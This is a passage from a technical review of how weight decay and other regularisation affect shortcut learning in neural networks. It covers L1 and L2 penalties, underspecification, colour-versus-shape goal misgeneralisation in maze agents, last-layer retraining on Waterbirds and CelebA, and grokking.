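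Decay does affect the balance in one way, by removing the influence of the starting weights. When B = 1, the gradient is the same for both weights, so training without decay changes their sum but not their difference. If w_dog starts at 0.5 and w_tree at −0.3, training raises their sum to 1, and they end at 0.9 and 0.1. With the starting values swapped, they end at 0.1 and 0.9. The output for a dog without a tree is w_dog − w_tree, so the first model outputs 0.8 and the second −0.8, although both give the same outputs on every training photograph.

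With weight decay, the difference shrinks by a constant factor at each step. At a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it halves about every 350 steps, and both runs end with equal weights. This is Krogh and Hertz's result about directions in which the inputs do not vary. Decay makes the outcome predictable but not necessarily right, since the run that began by favouring the dog loses that advantage.

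### Penalties that do not share

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, instead of the sum of their squares. Statisticians call this method the lasso and use it to set many weights to exactly zero. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that if two features are identical, any strictly convex penalty, such as the squared norm, gives them equal weights. Under L1, any split of the same total weight between them is equally good, as long as neither weight is negative.

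For B = 1, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75) all have an L1 penalty of λ, while their squared norms are 1, 0.5 and 0.625. An L1 model could therefore just as well use only the tree as only the dog. If the features differ in size, L1 puts all the weight on the larger one, while L2 spreads it in proportion to size. *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (Kempe and Rosenberg, 2019), a set of lecture slides, shows this for the same case. With B = 2, an L1 model ignores the dog. L1 is therefore a better choice than L2 when the dog is the larger feature, and a worse one when the tree is.

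Zou and Hastie wanted correlated features to share weight. They were selecting genes, and because genes in the same biological pathway tend to be active together, they preferred a method that kept the whole group. Kempe and Rosenberg give another reason for sharing, which is that the average of three equally noisy measurements of a quantity has a third of the variance of one. Both arguments assume that the correlated features are all legitimate evidence, which fails here because the tree is not a noisy measurement of the dog.

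Ordinary weight decay can behave like an L1 penalty in a network with more than one layer. In a diagonal network, for example, each feature passes through its own two weights in a row. The smallest L2 penalty for a combined weight θ is then 2λ|θ|, as in the earlier calculation of which features decay removes. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) states this equivalence for a single task, and *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) traces it through several earlier papers. Equal sharing is then only one of many solutions that have the same penalty.

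With three weights in a row, the penalty is 3λ|θ|^(2/3), and for B = 1 an equal split gives a penalty 26% larger than using either feature alone. Using either one alone is now a stable solution. Once the tree's three weights reach zero, they stay there, because the loss gradient on each is proportional to the product of the other two. The same can happen to the dog's weights. Small differences early in training can therefore determine which feature the finished network uses, and decay then makes that outcome permanent.

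Real networks mix their inputs, so weight decay can again spread weight across both features. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay in a two-layer ReLU network amounts to penalising each hidden unit by the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. This reduces the number of active units, but a single unit can take in both the dog and the tree. For B = 1, that unit needs input weights of length only 0.71 to produce the signal that would take a length of 1 from the dog alone. *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (2022) gives a similar rule for deep linear networks, where the pressure towards few directions increases with depth, but one direction can still combine both features. Whether weight decay spreads weight across both features or puts it all on a perfectly predictive shortcut therefore depends on the architecture.

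Learning speed also matters. A network may settle on whichever feature it learns to compute first, as in the XOR model, before weight decay has much effect.

### Colour against shape

Researchers have studied the role of chance most thoroughly with agents in mazes. In a 2022 experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train an agent to reach a goal. The goal was always a yellow line, so colour and shape were fully confounded. When the researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went to the gem, which looked like a preference for colour.

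Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and equally visible objects. This cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. Most settings had 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes for each pair of objects.

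Most agents trained on the yellow line still chose the yellow gem over a red line, though several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the alternative was a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. This is because images store yellow as high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent could find the yellow line through either. An agent that used the green channel could see a green line but not a red one.

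When agents chose between a red line and a green line on plain black backgrounds, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choice between those lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. So most of these agents had learned a single colour channel as their feature, rather than "yellow" or "line", and the seed determined which channel.

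Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why agents trained on a red line also split about evenly between preferring a yellow line and preferring a red gem, even though they could detect the red line through only one channel. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so an experiment with only ten agents would probably not have shown this behaviour.

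*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) later found the opposite preference. Brown and Young used 12 goal objects, combining three colours with four shapes. They analysed 108 agents, each trained to reach one object or two in sequence, and offered them pairs of objects that included new colours and shapes. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and crosses had the most influence. The preferences were fairly consistent. In 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. But Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, so their results give little evidence of how much the seed alone would change a preference. The two studies used different objects, and together they give no reason to expect either colour or shape to have more influence in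 general.

Brown and Young also fitted a simple model of how the preferences form, in which each feature has a salience that determines how fast its value grows. If we ignore the model's terms for confusing one feature with another, and start from zero, shape receives

s_shape²/(s_shape² + s_colour²)

of the goal's value, where the s's are the saliences. This is the minimum-norm formula, with B as the ratio of the saliences. In the model, a second stage of training changes the values only as far as the new goal requires. Earlier preferences therefore persist, like the starting difference between w_dog and w_tree, and the agents behaved in broadly this way. The model has no term for weight decay, so it leaves open how quickly decay would erase them.

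### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such cases underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the shortcut improves accuracy on that held-out data, so any well-trained model will use it. A drain on an X-ray is a structural problem if it reveals a diagnosis that the rest of the image does not. If the dog is always clearly visible, a model that ignores the tree would score just as well as one that uses it, but nothing in training favors the model that ignores it.

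A structural failure should appear in every training run, while underspecification makes runs differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a weak predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

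They found the same in the BERT language model. They trained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Some of the models relied heavily on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the similarity task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

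The example closest to the dog and the tree comes from genetics. Many genetic variants are nearly always inherited together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any variant in a cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from the same clusters. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their errors varied far more on people from other backgrounds. Across the models, the rank correlation between errors on the British data and errors on the other groups was only 0.135.

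Choosing the smallest weights that fit the training data does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed random-features models theoretically, taking the minimum-norm solution each time and varying only the random hidden units. Two such models had the same error on unshifted inputs, but a small input shift designed to harm one could triple its error and barely affect the other.

Testing which rule a model has learned requires inputs on which the possible rules disagree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tests networks that classify strings of brackets, which they could do by checking that the brackets nest properly or just by counting them. The test strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nest wrongly, so a network that checks nesting scores 100% and one that counts scores 0%. A single test may not be enough, because the rule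 can change during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models whose accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence was stable and nearly the same for every seed. On new kinds, some runs settled on one grammatical rule, while others kept switching between rules during training.

### Training models to disagree

When several rules fit the training data, one option is to learn more than one and choose later. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, or heads. Every head must predict the training labels, and the heads' predictions must be statistically independent on a second, unlabeled set of images from the setting where the model will be used. If that set includes images with only a dog, only a tree, both, and neither, a dog detector and a tree detector meet both requirements.

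Independence works better here than disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to a tree detector on the new images still relies on the tree.

Someone then has to choose a head. Lee and colleagues label the few new images on which the heads differ most, 16 by default, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them. Someone who knows which image region should matter can instead choose by looking at a map of the regions each head uses. DivDis therefore needs unlabelled images in which the correlation is broken, and either a handful of labels or human judgement.

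Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds after removing all counterexamples from the training set. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks. Choosing the better of those two networks with the same kind of labels gave only 36.0%. The maze agents differed by seed, but here retraining with a new seed was not enough to produce a network that used the bird, presumably because the background is much easier to learn. On the standard CelebA data, which contains counterexamples, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, while an earlier method tuned with group labels reached 81.1%.

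How well DivDis works depends on how often the shortcut matches the true label in the unlabelled images. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks so that the digit perfectly predicted the vehicle in the training set. They varied how often the two matched in the unlabelled set. DivDis did best when they matched half the time. D-BAT, a similar method that trains models to disagree outright, did best when they never matched. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other match rates, and both fell to chance as the match became perfect.

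Benoit and colleagues also found that the network's architecture and pretraining mattered. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and training more than two models didn't meaningfully help. A network can learn to disagree with a tree detector in many ways, and its tendencies still determine which one it learns.

Disagreement between models can at least show that the data are ambiguous. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) reports an experiment with coloured digits in which the colour predicted every training label. Three models trained to disagree became fully confident and disagreed completely on nearly all test images. This clearly shows the ambiguity, but it does not identify which model relies on the digit.

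Another approach uses labelled data from several sources and looks for features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. It needs a record of which source each example came from, and the shortcut's relation to the label must differ between sources. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the spurious correlation does not vary, the core features can remain impossible to identify even with unlimited data. For example, if the photographs came from ten dog-walking clubs that all met in woods, the tree would predict the label as well as the dog. Adding one club that meets on a beach would separate the two.

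## What happens in experiments that change only the weight decay?

In theory, weight decay can weaken a shortcut, leave it alone or strengthen it, depending on how common each feature is and how strong a signal it gives. Researchers test the effect in real networks by training the same network several times, changing only the decay strength. The benefit has been modest at best on natural photographs and text, but sometimes large on artificially modified images.

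### Four image datasets

Izmailov and colleagues ran a broad experiment of this kind in 2022. They took networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained them further with seven weight decay strengths between 0 and 0.01. Two of their four datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA. The third, FMOW, contains satellite images in 62 classes of land use, and its spurious feature is the region of the world. The fourth was the collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain.

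On Waterbirds and CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had lower worst-group accuracy than those trained with a suitable amount. On CelebA, training without decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of the seven settings, about 5 percentage points below the best. Three runs at the default strength of 0.0001 averaged 44.0% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the 5-point improvement is probably real, at a little over twice the standard deviation. But it is small, and even at the best setting the network got about half of the worst group wrong.

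The strength of these settings depends on the learning rate, because each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. The Waterbirds runs took about 15,000 steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.003 to zero. Over the whole run, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss would shrink by 0.2% at λ = 0.0001 and by 20% at λ = 0.01. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, which multiplies the effect of each update by about ten, the figures are 2% and 89%. The default decay therefore barely shrinks a pretrained network's weights, and only the top of the range tests strong decay.

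### Retraining the last layer

A network can fail on dogs without trees because it never learned to detect dogs well, or because it detects them but relies too much on trees in its prediction. Izmailov and colleagues distinguished these causes by retraining only the last layer, which combines the features from the earlier layers into a prediction.

Suppose the earlier layers compute x_dog and x_tree correctly, and the last layer outputs 0.3 · x_dog + 0.6 · x_tree. A photograph of a dog without a tree gets −0.3, so the network misclassifies it. We then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on photographs in which all four groups are equally common. The tree is uncorrelated with the label in these photographs, so the new layer gives x_tree no weight, and the network classifies every clear photograph correctly. If the earlier layers had computed only x_tree, no new last layer could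 classify more than half of the balanced photographs correctly. Accuracy after retraining therefore measures how well the earlier layers represent the core feature.

The new layer is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Izmailov and colleagues fitted it ten times on different balanced samples of held-out images and averaged the weights. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, so a balanced sample contains at most 728 images.

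On CelebA, retraining the last layer reversed the ranking, and the network trained without decay went from the worst of the seven to the best. Decay seems to have reduced the weight that the last layer gave to gender. If it had instead helped the network learn to recognise hair colour, the networks with decay should have kept their lead. Retraining reduced the weight on gender far more effectively. At the default decay strength, it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.0% to 89.4%, whereas choosing the best λ added about 5 points.

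Zero weight decay was also close to the best setting on Waterbirds after retraining. FMOW was the only dataset where some decay appeared to improve the features themselves.

Izmailov and colleagues found much the same for group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss and needs a group label for every training image. On Waterbirds, group DRO did much better than ordinary training, but the gap was no longer large after both models got a new last layer.

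| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped at its best point | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Group DRO, full length | 68.5% | 88.2% |

Ordinary training had produced features at least as good as those from group DRO, but had combined them badly. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, because their last layer already weighted the features well.

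Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns from training, though. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new last layer. Most of the information about birds it needed came from pretraining, and mild decay could do little to change that. On the other three datasets, further training improved the features of every network tested, so CelebA is more informative. Even there, one large pretrained network reached 88.3% without any training on CelebA.

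Retraining the last layer also works less well as a measurement on the X-rays. The dataset has no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so nobody can build a balanced sample from it. Retraining raised the worst-group AUC only from 0.688 to 0.716.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that no single layer, including the last, accounts for the extra errors that a shortcut causes. It compares networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data that contain a shortcut, and estimates how much each block of layers contributes to those errors. A new last layer can still correct for a shortcut that many layers helped to produce, as long as the core feature is still available.

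### A sweep on a language model

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the weight decay used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, on MultiNLI. In this sentence-comparison task, negation words such as "never" are a shortcut because they are much more common in pairs of sentences that contradict each other. The last row of the table gives the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier that uses the same features to detect these words instead of comparing the sentences.

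| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 30 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 66.1% | 63.2% | 43.0% | 23.4% | 15.2% | 1.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer | 73.8% | 74.6% | 66.0% | 39.9% | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Detecting negation | 83.6% | 90.1% | 94.4% | 66.0% | 59.3% | 53.0% |

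These values of λ are less extreme than they look because the learning rate started at only 0.00001. With the paper's usual batch size of 16, an unsupported weight would shrink over the whole run by 28% at λ = 1, 62% at λ = 3 and 96% at λ = 10. At λ = 0.1, a common setting for language models, it would shrink by only 3%.

No weight decay setting above zero improved worst-group accuracy. Raising it from 0 to 1 barely changed the features, but between 1 and 3 the network lost much of the core feature while the shortcut became easier to detect. We would expect this if decay first removes the feature that is harder to compute. The core feature is harder because the network must combine information from two sentences to judge whether one contradicts the other, while a single word can reveal negation, the shortcut.

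Another possible explanation is the loss of pretraining. Decay pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values, so strong decay also erases what BERT had learned. A BERT network trained from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 26.0%, or 45.4% after retraining the last layer. At λ = 10, the pretrained network did slightly worse than the randomly initialized one, so it had lost the benefit of its pretraining. The sweep cannot separate this loss from an effect of decay on the shortcut.

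Changing the model affected worst-group accuracy much more than changing the weight decay did. DeBERTa-Large, a newer and larger network, reached 81.2% with no weight decay, 15 points above BERT.

Weight decay during pretraining has no earlier skills to erase. When Han and colleagues pretrained language models with stronger decay, the models' features were easier for a linear classifier to read, and the models improved more from later fine-tuning. But a shortcut can also become easier to read, as negation did in BERT, so these results do not show whether the models would rely on shortcuts less.

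*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) compares weight decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.4 in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks had to tell whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even. In most training examples, the largest number had the same parity as the sum, which made it a shortcut. The main pattern was the same at both strengths: two-layer networks learned the true rule more often as the data became more imbalanced, but one-layer networks did not.

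The results at 0.4 were less stable than the overall success rate suggests. In one setting, 21 of 30 two-layer networks reached the accuracy that counted as learning the rule, but 15 of them then fell back almost to the shortcut's accuracy and only 6 kept the rule. Stopping each run at its best point would have given a success rate of 70% instead of 20%.

### Patterns in a handful of images

In theory, weight decay should help most with rare features. Yang and colleagues found that one to three marked images among 50,000 or more were enough for a network to associate the mark with a class. They then tested weight decay, random noise in the inputs and gradient clipping at a range of strengths. For the clothing pictures, they averaged the results over networks trained with 1 to 100 marked images, using five random seeds.

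Input noise, like weight decay, weakened the association without removing it. This fits the linear model, in which input noise acts as an L2 penalty.

Gradient clipping did not help without lowering accuracy. It limits how far the weights can move in one step, but the marked images recur in every pass through the data. Clipping probably failed because it does not shrink the weight that builds up over many small steps. Yang and colleagues also tried to make trained networks forget the marked images, either by continuing to train without them or by estimating and subtracting their influence, but neither approach was effective.

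Accuracy on unmarked CIFAR-10 images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Accuracy on marked images began to fall further once the training set contained about 10 to 100 marked images. The marked images were also easier for an attacker to identify as part of the training data, which matters if the images are private.

These results do not carry over to common shortcuts such as the background in Waterbirds, which agrees with the label in 95% of the training images.

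### Core features shrink too

Weight decay can help only if it weakens the shortcut more than it weakens the features the model should use. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examine when this condition fails. They separate known concepts, which an expert has listed as relevant, from unknown concepts, which are relevant but not listed. A penalty on the weights does not distinguish unknown concepts from shortcuts, and they prove that an L2 penalty shrinks both.

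The analysis also covers L1 and EYE, a penalty that is smaller for features on the expert's list. Both can increase the weight on a shortcut that correlates with several unknown concepts. For example, suppose the label is the sum of three core features, and the shortcut equals that sum in the training data. A model that uses only the core features needs three weights of 1, for an L1 penalty of 3λ, while a model that uses only the shortcut needs one weight of 1, for a penalty of λ. L1 therefore drops the core features. The L2 penalty is lowest with a weight of 0.75 on the shortcut and 0.25 on each core feature, so the shortcut supplies three quarters of the output.

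Hong and colleagues tested the penalties on synthetic data, coloured digits, MultiNLI and hospital records. They mostly applied the penalties to a linear layer on top of features that a network had already extracted, so the results show more about how a model weights its features, as in last-layer retraining, than about which features a deep network learns. They identify conditions under which a penalty removes the shortcut without harming the core features, but these are difficult for an engineer to apply because they depend on how the shortcut relates to concepts that nobody has listed.

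Weight decay can harm some classes more than others even when no one has identified a shortcut. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that, for networks trained on ImageNet, the amount of decay with the best average accuracy could substantially lower accuracy on particular classes. A large loss in one of a thousand classes barely changes the average, so an engineer who tunes weight decay on average accuracy can easily miss it.

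### Weight decay inside other methods

Some methods for removing shortcuts require people to mark the irrelevant part of each training image. One of them, Right for the Right Reasons (R³), combines ordinary weight decay with a penalty if the network's output responds to small changes in the marked region. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) noticed by accident in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* how much of R³'s success depended on weight decay.

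One of their datasets was DecoyMNIST, in which every handwritten digit has a small grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade matches the digit exactly in training but is random in testing. Ordinary training without decay reached a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%, and R³ reached 85.4%. Ghitu and colleagues then reduced the number of marked images, expecting R³ to get worse, but its accuracy hardly changed.

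Ghitu and colleagues varied the weight decay and the share of marked images together and plotted the results as heat maps. On DecoyMNIST, the accuracy of R³ and several related methods dropped quickly as decay moved away from its tuned value in either direction, while the share of marked images made no visible difference. In a separate experiment, they lowered the decay in proportion to the share of marked images, and R³'s performance deteriorated rapidly. Much of the benefit that earlier papers credited to the marks apparently came from weight decay.

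Weight decay helped even though the shortcut predicted every training label, plausibly because the patch was small. A digit covers many more pixels, and when two features predict the labels equally well, the minimum-norm solution relies mostly on the one with the larger signal. The result would probably be different if the patch filled half of the image. The network was also very simple, with one hidden layer of 512 units.

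The heat maps for a second dataset, of skin images with coloured patches, were less clear-cut. Fewer marks lowered accuracy slightly, but weight decay was still one of the most important settings. By contrast, Cert-R⁴, the strongest of Ghitu and colleagues' new methods, needed no weight decay on DecoyMNIST. It reached 94.7% accuracy and failed only when there were no marks.

### Decay compared with the learning rate

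The largest measured benefits of weight decay come from a paper that recommends something else. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained ResNet-18 networks on three artificial datasets:

- Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a digit is the shortcut and 2.5% of the training images are counterexamples;
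- MNIST-CIFAR, which joins a digit to a photograph, with the digit as the shortcut and 10% counterexamples;
- Double MNIST, which places a faint digit beside a bright one, with the bright digit as the shortcut and 2.5% counterexamples.

The experiments varied the learning rate and the L2 penalty separately, then combined an L2 penalty with a high learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each range of settings, measured on test images in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label.

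| Dataset | Learning rate only | L2 penalty only | High learning rate with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3–92.2% | 71.7–89.7% | 92.2–94.3% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3–47.5% | 24.2–47.1% | 46.9–48.3% |
| Double MNIST | 88.1–96.4% | 86.8–97.1% | 96.7–97.8% |

A well-chosen L2 penalty raised accuracy by 10 to 23 points over the worst setting. This was almost as much as a high learning rate raised it, and slightly more on Double MNIST. The main advantage of the high learning rate was that it also produced networks that were easier to compress. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy on all three datasets.

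Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect of the learning rate to confident mistakes. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly. Because the network follows the shortcut early in training, it soon becomes confidently wrong about the counterexamples, which then dominate the loss. For example, if 2.5% of the examples are counterexamples with a margin of −1 and the rest have a margin of 1, the counterexamples account for about 10% of the total cross-entropy loss. If all the outputs become five times larger, they account for 95%.

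This cannot easily explain the benefit of the L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small and so tends to keep the outputs small. A better candidate is the effective learning rate, which weight decay keeps high in networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNets. Barsbey and colleagues did not run the experiment that would settle this, which is to compare a network trained with weight decay to one trained without it but with the same effective learning rate throughout training.

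The gains are also much larger than those on CelebA, and several differences between the experiments could be responsible. Izmailov and colleagues started from pretrained networks and used weaker decay. Barsbey and colleagues trained these networks from scratch until they fitted every training image, and used artificial shortcuts that were very easy to learn. When they trained a pretrained transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2% as the learning rate changed by a factor of 1,000. Izmailov and colleagues found an effect of about this size for decay, which suggests that the dataset and the pretraining matter more than whether one changes the learning rate or the weight decay.

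Where weight decay helps at all, an intermediate strength tends to work best. This was also true in the CIFAR-10 sweep in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026). The table below gives λ as each paper states it, but the papers use different optimisers and learning rates, so equal values do not mean equally strong decay.

| Experiment | Data and model | λ | Measure | Result |
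|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | CelebA, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0 to 0.01 | Worst-group accuracy | No decay about 5 points below the best setting, but best after last-layer retraining |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Waterbirds, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0 to 0.01 | Worst-group accuracy | No decay below the best setting, but near the best after retraining |
| Izmailov and colleagues | FMOW, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0 to 0.01 | Accuracy in the worst region | Some decay helped even after retraining |
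| Izmailov and colleagues | MultiNLI, BERT | 0 to 100 | Worst-group accuracy | 66.1% at 0, 63.2% at 1, 43.0% at 3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Clothing pictures, 1 to 100 of them marked | A range of strengths | Share of test images that the mark moves towards its class | Lower at a suitable strength, but not zero |
| Hong and colleagues | Synthetic data, digits, text and hospital records, mostly linear layers | Several penalties | Weights on core features and shortcuts | L2 shrinks unknown core features along with shortcuts |
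| Ghitu and colleagues | DecoyMNIST, one hidden layer, trained with R³ | Values around the tuned one | Worst-group accuracy | Fell quickly away from the tuned value |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Three artificial image datasets, ResNet-18 | 0.0001 to 0.05 or 0.075 | Accuracy with the shortcut unrelated to the label | Best setting 10 to 23 points above the worst |
| *When Data Imbalance Helps* | Odd or even sums, two-layer transformer | 0.1 and 0.4 | Runs that learn the true rule | At 0.4, 21 of 30 reached it and 6 kept it |

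## Does a network drop a shortcut late in training under weight decay?

Some networks drop shortcuts late in training, but the evidence that weight decay causes this is weak. Most experiments on weight decay and shortcuts compare networks at the end of training, but a network that has learned a shortcut could still drop it much later if decay keeps pushing it towards a solution with smaller weights. Similarly, small networks that learn arithmetic memorise the answers first and learn the rule thousands of steps later.

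### Memorising first, generalising later

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising to new data. The standard example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1. It soon got every training sum right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

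They then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle, so that adding becomes rotating around a circle, and it does this at five different frequencies. Once they knew the method, they could trace its growth by removing those frequencies from the output at earlier points in training, or by keeping only those. They found three phases:

1. In passes 0 to 1,400, the network memorises the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies.
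2. In passes 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation method forms and gradually takes over on the training sums. The weight norm falls, but performance on new sums stays poor.
3. In passes 9,400 to 14,000, the clean-up phase, the memorised answers fade. The weight norm falls sharply, and the network starts to get new sums right.

Weight decay could plausibly explain the length of the clean-up phase. Each pass was a single training step, so a weight that received no gradient from the loss would shrink by 0.1% per pass, and to about 1% of its starting size over the 4,600 passes. Networks with weaker decay took longer to generalise, and networks with no regularisation did not generalise.

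### Why decay favours the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch by comparing the weight norms of circuits. A circuit here is any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into outputs. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large outputs with a smaller weight norm.

Suppose a network must output 1, and producing an output of s requires a squared weight norm of 4s² by memorising or s² by using the rule. Memorising alone gives a squared norm of 4. The smallest possible total is 0.8, which the network reaches by producing 0.8 of the output with the rule and 0.2 by memorising. If each mechanism instead passes through two weights in a row, its squared norm is proportional to s, and the total is smallest when the network uses only the rule. Varma and colleagues prove that both a mixture and a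 complete switch can occur in their simplified model.

The delay arises because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, the network switched to the rule late in training when the rule was slower to learn but more efficient than memorising. When the rule was less efficient, the network never switched. When the network learned the rule as fast as it memorised, there was no delay.

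Memorising requires larger weights for each additional example, while the rule covers new examples with the same weights. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than the rule. This size should not depend on the weight decay strength λ, because λ multiplies both squared norms equally.

Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the sums until they had learned the rule, then continuing training on a smaller set. Below a certain set size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every decay strength they tried. In 200 runs with slightly more data than their estimate of the critical size, at least six networks generalised only partly, one of them with 83% accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of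 neural networks, still cites these predictions in support of the efficiency account. If the account is right, stronger decay makes a network switch solutions sooner but does not change which one it ends up with.

The account is incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends toward small weights, as weight decay does. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, grokking occurs without weight decay.

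### When the first solution is a shortcut

Unlike a list of memorised answers, a tree detector needs no extra weight norm to handle another photograph of a dog beside a tree. More data from the same source therefore makes the shortcut less efficient only by adding counterexamples, which the network has to memorise.

In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs and 50 counterexamples, relying on the tree takes a squared norm of about 201. If every dog is clearly visible, relying on the dog takes a squared norm of only 1, so weight decay favours switching to the dog. With the noisy dog feature, relying on the dog takes about 501, so weight decay favours keeping the tree, as in the theorems where the shortcut has the smaller norm. The efficiency account therefore predicts that networks will drop the shortcut late in training on some datasets but not on others.

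Even when the core feature is more efficient, the change need not be sudden. Varma and colleagues say the transition in modular addition is sharp because no circuits lie between pure memorising and the rule. They expect realistic networks to contain many circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies. A network might then shift from using the tree to using the dog too gradually for anyone to notice a transition.

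### A formula for the delay

If decay has to shrink the weights from the norm of the first solution to that of the second, we can estimate how long this takes. AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the number of steps is, up to a constant factor,

(1/ηλ) · ln(V₁/V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the squared norms of the first and second solutions. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a ratio of 10, this gives about 23,000 steps. With λ = 0.01, it gives 230,000.

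The formula works well for modular arithmetic. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in 293 runs on small artificial tasks and found it nearly proportional to 1/λ (R² = 0.97). One task was sparse parity, where the label depends on whether the sum of a few inputs is odd. On this task, the weight norm was larger after training than when the network first fitted the data. As the formula implies, none of the 15 sparse parity runs showed a delay.

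However, a network can switch without any fall in its weight norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled a network's weights after every training step to hold the norm constant. The network still learned modular addition at every norm they tried, but more slowly at larger norms. Holding the norm at 1.15 times its usual value at grokking, instead of 0.85 times, made grokking take about 19 times as long. Layer normalisation altered the effect, because it makes much of the network scale-invariant.

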